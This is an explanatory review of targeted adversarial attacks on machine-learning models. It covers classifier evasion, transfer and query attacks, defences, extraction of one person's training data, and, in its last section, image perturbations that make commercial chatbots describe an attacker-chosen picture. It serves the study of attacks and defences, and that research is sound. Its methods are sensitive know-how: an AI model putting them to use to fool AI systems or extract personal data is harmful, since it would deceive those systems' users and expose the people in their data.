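# Adversarial attacks with a chosen outcome, including the extraction of one person's training data

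## What it means for an attacker to choose the outcome

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates these attacks from ordinary computer break-ins. An attacker can mislead a system that has learned statistical patterns by giving it an input or training example built for that purpose, and may also get it to reveal parts of its training data, all without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in the server.

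An *untargeted attack* succeeds if it produces any error or leak, while a *targeted attack* succeeds only if it produces one result that the attacker chose in advance. For example, researchers have printed eyeglass frames that can serve either purpose against face recognition. Someone who wears them to avoid being recognized can accept any wrong name, but someone trying to enter a building as a particular employee needs the system to return that employee's name. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls the first aim "dodging" and the second "impersonation". The same distinction applies to leaks. A critic who wants to show that a chatbot exposes personal data can use anybody's telephone number, but a stalker needs the number of a specific person.

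### Training, prediction and memorisation

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the function, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. In supervised learning, each example has a label, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. After training, the developer deploys the model to compute outputs for new inputs, a stage called inference.

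An attacker can change or add training data in order to change the trained model, which is called poisoning, or give a finished model an input with small, deliberate alterations, which is called evasion. Evasion attackers usually work within a perturbation budget, the largest change they may make, so that a person looking at an altered photograph of a cat, for example, still sees a cat.

A classifier computes a score for each of its classes and outputs the class with the highest score as the label. In an invented example, a photograph of a cat scores 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", and an attacker's alterations change the scores to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The label is now "dog", so the attack has succeeded if the attacker wanted any error but failed if the attacker wanted "fox", even though the score for "fox" went up.

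Language models, the systems behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The chance of producing a particular passage word for word is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.5, the chance is about one in a quadrillion. If each has probability 0.99, the chance is about 60%.

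When a model gives probabilities that high to a long and unusual passage, it has probably memorised the passage, meaning that it has stored a particular training example in a form that somebody can reproduce. The model has no index of what it has stored. Engineers may not be able to remove memorisation without making the model less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Feldman that a model must memorise training labels to come close to the lowest achievable error on new data. They also regard larger models as more likely to reproduce training data exactly.

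### What "targeted" refers to

*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers in terms of class scores. Let f(x) be the class with the highest score for an input x, and let c be the true class of x. An untargeted attacker looks for an altered input x′, close to x, such that f(x′) ≠ c. A targeted attacker picks a class t other than c, then looks for an x′ close to x such that f(x′) = t.

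The terminology is inconsistent. Some authors call untargeted attacks "error-generic" or "indiscriminate" and targeted ones "error-specific". "Targeted" is more confusing, because it once described an attack on a chosen *input* but now commonly describes an attack that aims at a chosen *output*. *Security Matters* (2018) traces this confusion to an older taxonomy by Barreno. The older sense survives in "targeted poisoning", which NIST uses for poisoning that changes the model's answers on a small number of chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. The two senses often overlap in practice. Someone who poisons a malware filter to let one particular program through has chosen the input and, because the filter has only two answers, the output too.

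A targeted attack's success rate depends on which starting and target classes are counted. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the risk for one pair of classes (turning "cat" into "fox"), the risk for one target class averaged over all starting classes, and the average over all pairs. An attack that is easy on average can still be much harder for one target than for the others. The paper also excludes images that the classifier already assigned to the target class before the attack, since counting them would credit the attacker with the classifier's own mistakes.

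### Objectives and access

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by which property of the system the attacker violates. In an *availability breakdown*, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system. Spam filters, an early example, raised many more false alarms after being poisoned with spam full of words from legitimate mail. In an *integrity violation*, the system keeps running, but its output serves the attacker's purpose instead of the one its owner built it for. In a *privacy compromise*, the attacker learns restricted information about the training data or the model. For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues also include *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on output.

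Whether an attack is targeted is separate from its objective. An integrity attacker may want a model to give any wrong label or one particular label, or want a software agent to misbehave in any way or take one specific action. A privacy attacker may want any training record or the record of a chosen person. Membership inference is inherently targeted because it tests whether a given record was in the training data. Availability attacks are mostly indiscriminate, though Vassilev and colleagues describe hidden instructions that switch off a single function of a chatbot, such as its search tool.

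An integrity attacker tries to make the system produce a label or action that it would not otherwise have produced, whereas a privacy attacker who wants a training record depends on whether the model stored that record. In most cases, that was determined during training, before the attack began.

What attackers can do depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they know the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the target class's score. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the model's design but not its parameters. Black-box systems also differ in how much they reveal. If the system returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can see whether each attempt raises the target class's score. If it returns only the final label,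 the attacker can see that an attempt failed but not how close it came.

An attacker without white-box access to the target model may build the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, and rely on transfer, which means the attack also works on the target. Some attackers can alter part of the training data, change the model's parameters, or edit web pages and documents that the system will read while it works.

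### Why the untargeted goal is never harder

Among the altered versions of one photograph that stay within the budget, let U be the set that the classifier gets wrong, and T the set that it assigns to the target class t. Because t is not the true class, every member of T is also in U. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one, so the untargeted goal is never the harder of the two. U is the union of the sets T for all the wrong classes. The survey *Adversarial Examples* uses this to construct an untargeted attack by running several targeted attacks and keeping the result with the smallest change. With only two classes, there is only one wrong class, so U and T are the same set and the two goals are identical.

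The argument concerns which successes exist, so a poorly designed untargeted program can still miss an error that a good targeted program finds. The argument also doesn't establish how much harder targeted attacks are than untargeted ones, and intuition about this is misleading. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) gives the usual explanation for the difference, which is that the attacker has less room to reach one chosen label. If only the number of acceptable labels mattered, a targeted attack on a classifier with 30 classes would be about 29 times harder than an untargeted one.

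The measured increase in distortion is far smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked image classifiers with white-box access, on sets of photographs of vegetable seeds (15 classes) and food (30 classes) and on AI-generated images that the classifier had to trace to one of 10 generators. They prepared each set at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and for each they used the classifier that had best resisted untargeted attack. They measured distortion as the mean squared change per pixel value and compared the levels at which 90% of attacks succeeded. Targeted attacks needed about 2.2 to 3.9 times the distortion of untargeted ones when averaged over target classes, and about 3.0 to 6.5 times for the hardest target class. Because these ratios compare squared changes, the typical change to a pixel value was only about 1.5 to 2 times as large on average, and at most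 about 2.5 times as large for the hardest class. On the 30-class food images, the average ratio fell from 3.6 at the lowest resolution to 2.6 at the highest. No combination of starting class and target class proved practically unattainable.

They also offer a theoretical explanation for the small gap. In a space with very many dimensions, a region that fills even a modest fixed share of the volume lies close to almost every point, so moving an image into one such region takes little more change than moving it out of the region of its true class. The proof assumes that each class's images spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images, but their own measurements contradict this. The volume each real class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, and with realistic values a bound of this kind falls below zero and predicts nothing. The small gap is therefore well measured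 on these three sets of images, but its explanation remains open.

An old disagreement over whether targeted or untargeted attacks are "stronger" seems to be largely about what the word means. According to *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021), Carlini and Wagner held that targeted attacks are stronger, while Kurakin and colleagues held that they are much weaker. The paper supports Kurakin's view, based on classifier accuracy. On a standard set of handwritten digits, its targeted attacks lowered an undefended classifier's accuracy by less than 3%, while untargeted versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack pushed it below 1%. But a successful targeted attack also causes an error, so such a small drop means that nearly all of the targeted attempts failed, at least as the paper ran them. The two views can both be right, because a targeted attack pursues a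 more demanding goal and will often do less damage overall as a result.

### A target that may not be there

A chosen outcome can be harder to get than just any outcome because fewer results count as success, the target may be out of reach, and the attacker may have no way to check the answer. In image classification, the difficulty comes mainly from having fewer acceptable results, and an attacker can often overcome it by changing the picture somewhat more. Attacks on training data are different, as an example with invented numbers shows.

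Suppose a company trains a model on the records of 100,000 people, and the model memorises 1,000 of those records. An untargeted attacker, who will accept anyone's record, can succeed with any of the 1,000. A targeted attacker, who wants the record of one person picked at random from the 100,000, has at most a 1% chance of success. If the attacker's method extracts any given memorised record one time in ten, the untargeted attacker can expect about 100 records, while the targeted attacker has a 0.1% chance of success. A perfect method would raise these figures to 1,000 records and 1%. More queries could not raise the targeted attacker's chance above 1%, because the other 99,000 records cannot be recovered from the model.

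The 1% ceiling applies to a person picked at random. Somebody whose details appear throughout the training data may well be among the 1,000. Prior knowledge also helps the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction generally works better when the attacker gives the model more specific and complete information at the start. This improves the odds of extracting a record only if the model has stored it.

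The remaining difficulty is knowing when the attack has worked. An attacker who sends an altered image to a classifier can tell immediately from the label it returns. But suppose the model in the example returns something resembling a record for every name. Of the 100,000 answers, at most 1,000 are genuine, apart from occasional lucky guesses, and the rest may look just as convincing. An untargeted attacker can compare the answers with an outside source and keep the ones that match. A targeted attacker has only one answer to check, and would have had little need for the model if an outside source already contained the correct one.

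Real language models produce such false answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite results in which certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, but they warn that a model may attach the information to the wrong owner. Membership inference offers a partial check, and researchers have used it to identify which passages in a large quantity of generated text came from the training data. But even a correct result would show only that an address was in the data, not that it belongs to the person the attacker asked about.

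## Changing an image so that a classifier reports a chosen class

The attacker's main difficulty is to reach the chosen class with a change small enough for people to overlook. The difficulty depends mostly on the attacker's access to the model. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every test image with white-box access. Early attackers who had to build the image on a different model almost never got their chosen label.

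### The nearest class and the chosen class

For a linear classifier, we can easily calculate how much more an attacker must change an image to get a chosen class than to get any wrong class. Each class has a weight vector, a list with one number per pixel. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant.

Suppose a photograph scores 5 for its true class, 4 for a strong rival and 1 for a weak rival, and any two of the three weight vectors are a distance of 2 apart. An alteration of length d can close the gap between two classes' scores by at most 2d, the distance between their weight vectors multiplied by the length of the alteration. The strong rival trails the true class by 1, so an alteration of length 0.5 can bring it level, and a slightly longer one can change the label, which is all an untargeted attacker needs. The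 weak rival trails by 4, so an attacker who wants that label needs an alteration of length at least 2, four times as long.

An alteration of length 2 directly toward the boundary between the true class and the weak rival makes those two scores equal, but the strong rival's score is still higher, so the classifier reports the strong rival. To have the weak rival reported, the attacker has to raise its score above those of all the other classes at once. Here that takes a length of about 2.08, at which all three scores are equal.

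A class with a low starting score isn't necessarily hard to target. If the low-scoring class's weight vector were 8 away from the true class's, instead of 2, an alteration of 0.5 could close the same gap of 4.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

In a neural network, the scores do not change at a constant rate as the image changes, so an attacker cannot calculate the smallest alteration directly from the weights. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for it by gradient descent, which improves a solution in many small steps. They started from the attacker's problem, which is to find the smallest alteration δ such that the classifier labels x + δ as t and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

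A program cannot work on that directly, because the label stays the same until it suddenly flips and so gives no hint of progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the label with a loss that falls gradually. Write Z_i(x′) for the raw score of class i, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The targeted loss is

g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

With κ set to 0, the loss is the strongest other class's lead over the target, and it reaches zero when the two are level. In the linear example, it starts at 4 for the weak rival. The strongest other class can change during the search, so the loss accounts for a third class if one takes the lead.

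Carlini and Wagner gave no separate loss for untargeted attacks. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of black-box attacks, wrote the untargeted counterpart out. In the same notation, with y for the true class, it is

max( 0, Z_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} Z_j(x′) )

This is the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. In the linear example, it starts at 1.

The attack then minimises the size of the alteration plus c times the loss, where the constant c sets how heavily progress toward the target counts against distortion. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, while if it is too large, the first steps take the steepest route toward the target regardless of distortion. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with more distortion than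 necessary. They searched for the smallest c that worked, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 descent steps in each. To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, they wrote it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and let w vary freely.

The choice of loss strongly affects whether a targeted attack succeeds. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven losses. On images of digits, a margin calculated from raw scores reached the hardest target class in 100% of attempts, but a version calculated from probabilities did so in only 18%. The paper links the problems with some of the other losses to the constant c. The probability of an unlikely class barely changes near the original image and then rises exponentially, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large later on. A failed targeted attack may therefore reflect a badly chosen loss rather than a robust classifier.

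The last part of the formula is the confidence margin κ. With κ at 0, the program stops as soon as the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes, and with κ at 20 it continues until the target leads by 20. A higher κ distorts the image more, which attackers with white-box access don't need, but it helps when the image must also work on a second model. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers, each on half of the data, then built images using one and tested them on the other. The share of images that also worked on the second classifier rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, reaching nearly 100%.

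They reported the size of the alteration in three ways. L2 is its length, as in the linear example, L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. Besides the digits (MNIST), they used small colour photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). Every attack in the table succeeded on every image.

| Images and measure | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
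|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 (any error) | 0.96 | 2.22 (least likely class) |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 (any error) | 0.006 | 0.01 (least likely class) |
| ImageNet, L0 | 48 pixels (any error) | 410 pixels | 5,200 pixels (least likely class) |

The CIFAR-10 figure for the easiest target is somewhat too low as a measure of effort, because the classifier was right only 80% of the time and an image that it already mislabels needs no change to reach its easiest wrong class. The ImageNet experiments used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

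How much harder it is to force a chosen class than to cause any error depends heavily on how the change to the image is measured. On ImageNet, forcing the least likely class took about 7 times the L2 distortion needed to cause any error, but only 2.5 times the L∞ distortion and more than 100 times as many changed pixels. An attacker who may adjust every pixel slightly can therefore choose the class with little extra distortion. The largest change to any pixel was 0.01, which is between two and three of the usual 256 brightness levels. An attacker who has to leave most of the image untouched must change far more pixels to choose the class, although the 5,200 pixels required are still only about 6% of the image.

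Earlier researchers had difficulty reaching a chosen class partly because of their search methods. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction helps the attack. On ImageNet it made the classifier mislabel every image, but it reached an average target class only 2% of the time and the least likely class never. A version that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time reached an average target class in 99% of attempts and the least likely class in 98%.

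Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities a first network assigns instead of on plain labels. The defence had reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on every image, though the average L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with the defence in place. Carlini and Wagner judged the defence to be of marginal value.

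### Building the image on another model

All of this assumes white-box access. Without it, the attacker can build the image on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the model under attack. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested how often a second model also reports the chosen label. They used five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets of different sizes, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly and gave each a target label with a meaning far from the true one. Then they built altered images on each model and tested them on the other four.

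Between 61% and 95% of untargeted images fooled the second model, depending on the pair of models, with an average of about 80% over the 20 pairs. Targeted images always fooled the model they were built on, but the second model assigned the chosen label to between 0% and 4% of them, about 1.6% on average. Larger distortion did not help. Counting a success whenever the target appeared among the second model's five most probable classes raised the best result to only 10%.

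Choosing the label meant that Carlini and Wagner's attacker needed a few times more L2 distortion, but here it cut the success rate by a factor of about 50. To look for the reason, Liu and colleagues studied the geometry of the models. They started from one photograph of an anemone fish, moved through the space of images along two directions, one of them VGG-16's gradient, and mapped which label each model gave at every point.

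All five models stopped reporting the true class at nearly the same boundary, so an alteration that crossed it for one model usually crossed it for the others. Beyond the boundary, the models gave different wrong labels. The three ResNets shared the first wrong label, "orange", but their labels also differed further out. No model's map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, which also helps to explain why a method that moves in a single direction so rarely finds a chosen class.

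The maps cover two directions from one photograph, and Liu and colleagues call the explanation partial, but it fits the linear example. There, the shortest alteration that reaches the weak rival leaves all three classes tied. On a second classifier with slightly different weights, any of the three could come out ahead. Two of those results would be errors, which is enough for an untargeted attacker, but only one is the chosen class. Carlini and Wagner's margin κ counters this by moving the image well past the tie.

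Liu and colleagues addressed this by attacking several models at once. They averaged the probabilities that four models gave to the target class, searched for an alteration that raised the average, and tested the result on a fifth. The fifth model now reported the chosen class in 46%, 43% and 38% of cases when it was one of the three ResNets, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The two lower figures are probably a better guide to how the attack would work on an unfamiliar system, because the images tested on each ResNet were built partly using the other two. The targeted images were also more distorted than before, with a root mean square change of about 30 brightness levels per pixel value, up from 23. Untargeted images built on four models fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with a distortion of about 17.

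They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. Of the targeted images built using four models, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% received a label close to the target. For images built using VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai used a different set of labels, so the researchers had to judge closeness by eye. People who attack commercial chatbots that read images have since faced the same obstacle, because they cannot inspect the model either.

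### Asking the target model

An attacker who can send images to the target model does not need a surrogate. If the model returns scores, the attacker can start from the original photograph, try small changes and keep those that reduce the margin loss. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image the model already assigns to the target class and move it step by step toward the original photograph as long as the label stays the same.

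Both methods are slow. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. An attacker with white-box access can find the effect of changing each value in a single calculation, whereas one who can only query the classifier has to estimate those effects from samples.

Zheng and colleagues tested 29 query-based methods. They allowed each method 10,000 queries per image when any error counted as success and 100,000 when the goal was a chosen class, because most of the targeted attacks did not succeed on a single image with the lower limit. The target was the class in the middle of the model's ranking for the photograph, so it was neither the easiest nor the hardest. Even with the higher limit, targeted attacks used more queries and succeeded less often. The researchers set both limits, so the tenfold difference does not mean that a chosen class takes ten times as many queries on average.

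The most successful methods combined queries to the target model with a surrogate model. They used the surrogate's gradient to choose a direction for changing the image and corrected that direction using the target's outputs. One such method, MCG, ranked first among attacks that use scores, and another, CISA, ranked first among those that use only labels. Both ranked first for targeted and untargeted attacks.

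### Narrowing the transfer gap

Transfer attacks with a chosen class remained difficult for years after Liu and colleagues' experiment. Zheng and colleagues allowed these attacks twice as large a perturbation as untargeted ones, generally ran them for more steps, and used a loss intended to help them, but most methods still could not make other models output the chosen class.

The exceptions modified the surrogate before attacking it. The best targeted method in the comparison, the Bayesian attack, fine-tunes one surrogate to produce many slightly different versions and attacks them together. This requires extra training, but it extends Liu and colleagues' idea of attacking several models. An alteration that exploits a peculiarity of one version will tend to fail on the rest.

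Other researchers have used surrogates trained to resist very small alterations. Such a model depends less on faint patterns that other networks may ignore, so an alteration that fools it is more likely to contain something that other networks also associate with the target class. A related approach alters the image so that the surrogate's internal features for it become more like those for real pictures of the target class.

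However, alterations that carry recognisable features require large changes to the image. Zheng and colleagues found that four untargeted methods that try to change what the image appears to depict did very well when large changes were allowed, but fell behind when only small ones were. In one series, the classifier eventually labelled a photograph of a dam "bubble", but only once the bubble-like pattern was plainly visible.

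Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made these comparisons stricter in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. These steps run on the surrogate, so they take computing time but no queries to the target model.

Liu and colleagues' 80% came from untargeted images whose pixels typically changed by about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Wang and colleagues let no pixel value change by more than 16, and under this tighter limit even untargeted attacks did not transfer reliably. A basic attack built on ResNet-50 fooled that model 99.6% of the time but seven other ordinary models only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. A stronger method, GRA, fooled those seven 46.3% to 84.6% of the time.

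*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) produces its pictures with an image generator, steered toward the target class by a ResNet-50 classifier, rather than adding faint noise. It then tests the finished pictures, unchanged, on five other classifiers. The attack transferred best when the steering took place while the generator was repainting part of the picture. An attack counted as a success if the target was among a classifier's five most probable classes. This test is lenient because the true class may still rank first. A separate average leaves out pictures for which the target was in the top five before the attack.

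The images transferred best to ConvNeXt-B, a fairly recent design, and worst to the older VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues had found roughly the opposite for untargeted query attacks, where a smaller ConvNeXt was among the hardest models to fool and VGG-19 among the easiest. So a model that resists one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another.

None of these methods is guaranteed to succeed. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks, like known black-box methods in general, do not guarantee success on the target model. It proposes a method that provably computes adversarial images.

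### What adversarial training achieves

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. In the linear example, this amounts to moving the boundaries further from the photograph, which hinders both targeted and untargeted attacks.

Adversarial training takes extra computing time and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The ImageNet figures that Zheng and colleagues list suggest that newer designs lose less accuracy. Training against changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 64%. Two newer designs lost less, with Swin-B falling from 85% to 76% and ConvNeXt-B from 84% to 76%. After adversarial training, these two are therefore about as accurate on unaltered images as an ordinary ResNet-50.

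Adversarial training is quite effective against attacks transferred from ordinary surrogates. Zheng and colleagues found that untargeted images built on ordinary models rarely fooled adversarially trained ones. The two kinds of model respond to different spatial frequencies (coarser or finer patterns in the image). An attacker can partly overcome this defence by using an adversarially trained surrogate, because attacks transferred much better between models of the same kind. For example, an alteration built on an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B worked better against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than one built on an ordinary ResNet-50 did.

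Success rates against adversarially trained models may overstate the attack's effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the basic attack scored 39.7% against one such model and GRA scored 49.7%, a small gap for two methods that differ so much elsewhere. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, and many of the errors may have nothing to do with the attack. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, adversarially trained ResNet-50s mislabelled between 36% and 57% of unaltered images. Such mistakes barely help a targeted attacker, because with 1,000 classes an accidental label will seldom be the chosen one.

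The defence is weaker against an attacker who has time to make many queries. Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on adversarially trained ResNets with a limit of 100,000 queries per image. Some older methods often failed on every image, but MCG's success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than against the undefended model, and two methods that use only labels still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Two other defences in the comparison act while the model is running. One adds random noise to each input, which mostly raised the number of queries an attacker needed. The other, AAA, gives misleading feedback to attackers who rely on scores, which sends their search in the wrong direction. It markedly reduced their success without any retraining, but it does not protect against attackers who use only labels or who alter the training images rather than the finished model's input.

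## Making commercial chatbots describe a chosen picture

Most commercial chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, using a vision-language model. The owner usually keeps the model's parameters secret, so an attacker has only black-box access. The attacker picks a source picture and a target picture, alters the source slightly, uploads it and asks for a description. A targeted attack succeeds if the chatbot describes the target, and an untargeted one if the description no longer fits the source. The altered picture contains no written command, which distinguishes this method from attacks that hide instructions in content for AI agents to read.

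Because a chatbot can produce any sentence, while a classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, researchers must decide how closely a chatbot's description has to match the target for an attack to count as a success. Their success rates depend heavily on that decision.

### Open encoders as surrogates

A vision-language model first passes a picture through an image encoder, a network that turns it into lists of numbers called features. A connecting module converts the features into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder is often a small part of the model. It held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in four open models that Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. If an attacker can make the encoder produce roughly the features of the target picture, the language model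 will tend to describe the target.

The encoders inside commercial chatbots are secret, but several good ones are public. The best known, CLIP, learned from pictures paired with captions to give a picture and its caption similar features. An attacker can use public encoders as surrogates and look for an alteration δ that minimises, on average over the encoders,

1 − cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) )

Here f(x) is the feature vector an encoder computes for the whole picture, and cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. No pixel value may change by more than the perturbation budget.

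In early transfer attacks, chosen labels rarely carried over from one classifier to another because the classifiers had different wrong labels beyond the boundary of the true class. Features depend less on any one model's boundaries. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, argue that models trained on different data and with different methods must all identify the main objects in a picture. An unfamiliar model is therefore likely to interpret an alteration the same way if it contains recognisable details of the target's objects. The goal is also less strict than matching a class label, since many sentences can describe the same picture.

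Matching features is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues examined failed images from earlier attacks and found alterations spread almost evenly over the picture, with no clear detail. About 20% of the chatbots' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Their method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of at least half of the altered picture at each step, resizes it to the original dimensions and moves its features toward the target's. Because the crop changes every time, the alteration has to convey the target in many parts of the picture. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the chatbots, which suggests that the alteration was fitted too closely to the surrogates. Li and colleagues reported success above 90% for M-Attack on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

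Encoders also rely on quite different parts of a picture, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) found in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* when they compared 10 encoders on one image. Their attack covers parts of the source picture, asks a vision-language model about what remains, and concentrates the alteration where the answers change most. By their own scoring, the best success rate was 93% when they questioned an open model and 97% when they questioned the commercial target itself, so access to the target added little.

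### Results on five commercial models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test on recent models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches the features of the altered picture to those of the target, both for the whole picture and for small patches. It sorts each picture's patches into 10 groups and pairs similar groups across the two pictures, relaxing the match where a group has no good counterpart. It also repeats each step at five brightness levels with random colour shifts, which makes the alteration depend less on exact pixel values. The full attack had a mean success rate of 85.5% on six commercial models. This fell to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes, and to 69.2% without the patch matching.

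For the main tests, Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 randomly chosen target photographs. They used five open surrogates, three of them versions of CLIP, and let each pixel value change by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The commercial model then described the altered photograph and the target photograph in no more than 25 words each. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

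In August 2026 they ran this test on five models and repeated it with two earlier attacks. These were M-Attack-v2, a revised version of M-Attack, and MPCAttack, which combines features from several kinds of encoder. All three attacks used the same surrogates, budget and number of steps.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
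| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

By this measure, an attacker could get the chosen description in more than half of attempts on every model without querying that model while building the image. The GPT-5.6 models resisted best, but IAU-FOA succeeded against them about twice as often as the earlier attacks had, so much of their apparent resistance had come from the weakness of those attacks.

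Results from small samples need some caution. On six slightly older commercial models, IAU-FOA scored 85.5% with 100 pairs of pictures but 75.0% with 1,000. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also lost about 10 points each, so the 100 pairs were probably easier. Jia and colleagues had tuned IAU-FOA's settings on 100 pairs, but that would not explain why the other two attacks' scores fell as well.

### Fooling the model and reaching the target

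When an attack fails, the chatbot may have described the source picture correctly, or it may have described something in neither picture. A single success rate does not separate these outcomes. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately, using a GPT-4 judge to decide whether each altered picture fooled the model and whether the answer had the chosen meaning. The attacker starts from a target sentence, generates pictures of it, and picks the five that the surrogate scores as the best fit. The attack then matches features at several depths of the encoder instead of only at the end.

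On 100 pairs, with changes limited to 16 brightness levels, the attack fooled GPT-4o 97% of the time and produced the chosen meaning 79% of the time. The figures were 89% and 67% for Gemini 2.0, and 67% and 26% for Claude 3.5. If every picture that produced the chosen meaning also counted as fooling the model, then about four in five of the pictures that fooled GPT-4o produced that meaning, compared with about two in five for Claude 3.5.

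Wang, Luo and colleagues also ran M-Attack on GPT-4o, where it fooled the model 87% of the time and reached the chosen meaning 47% of the time. Li and colleagues had reported a success rate of more than 90% on the same model. The two tests used different pictures, and one specified the target as a sentence. A difference in what the judges accepted may explain part of the gap.

Shrinking the budget lowers an attack's success rate more when the attacker wants a chosen meaning than when any error will do. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and a third as many steps, SGHA-Attack still fooled GPT-4o 61% of the time but reached the target only 20% of the time. On Claude 3.5, it reached the target 3% of the time.

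Changes within a budget of 16 levels aren't necessarily invisible either. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that structural similarity to the original picture, which is 1 for an identical copy, fell from 0.89 at 8 levels to 0.75 at 16. In one of their successful examples, Claude 3.5 described the chosen cat by a window but called the picture a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering". An attacker who needs a person to trust the description could count that as a failure.

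Zini and colleagues found a much wider gap between untargeted and targeted attacks, even with white-box access to the encoder. Across four open models, untargeted attacks succeeded 93% to 99.8% of the time. Targeted attacks on 1,000 random pairs succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision, 9% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL, 26% to 30% on FastVLM and 41% to 47% on Granite-Vision, depending on the budget. Budgets ranged from about 13 to about 51 brightness levels.

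These targeted rates are mostly lower than those IAU-FOA reached on closed models, even though the attacker here could compute gradients through the encoder under attack. The method was simpler, with 50 steps and none of the crops or brightness changes that make the newer attacks transfer. The judge was also different, a small model that only checked whether two descriptions had the same main idea. Quadrupling the budget did not raise the 2% rate on Phi-3.5-Vision at all. Zini and colleagues regard the model as highly robust, but this result suggests that the search was failing for some reason other than too small a budget. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses showed that a poor search can easily make a model look robust.

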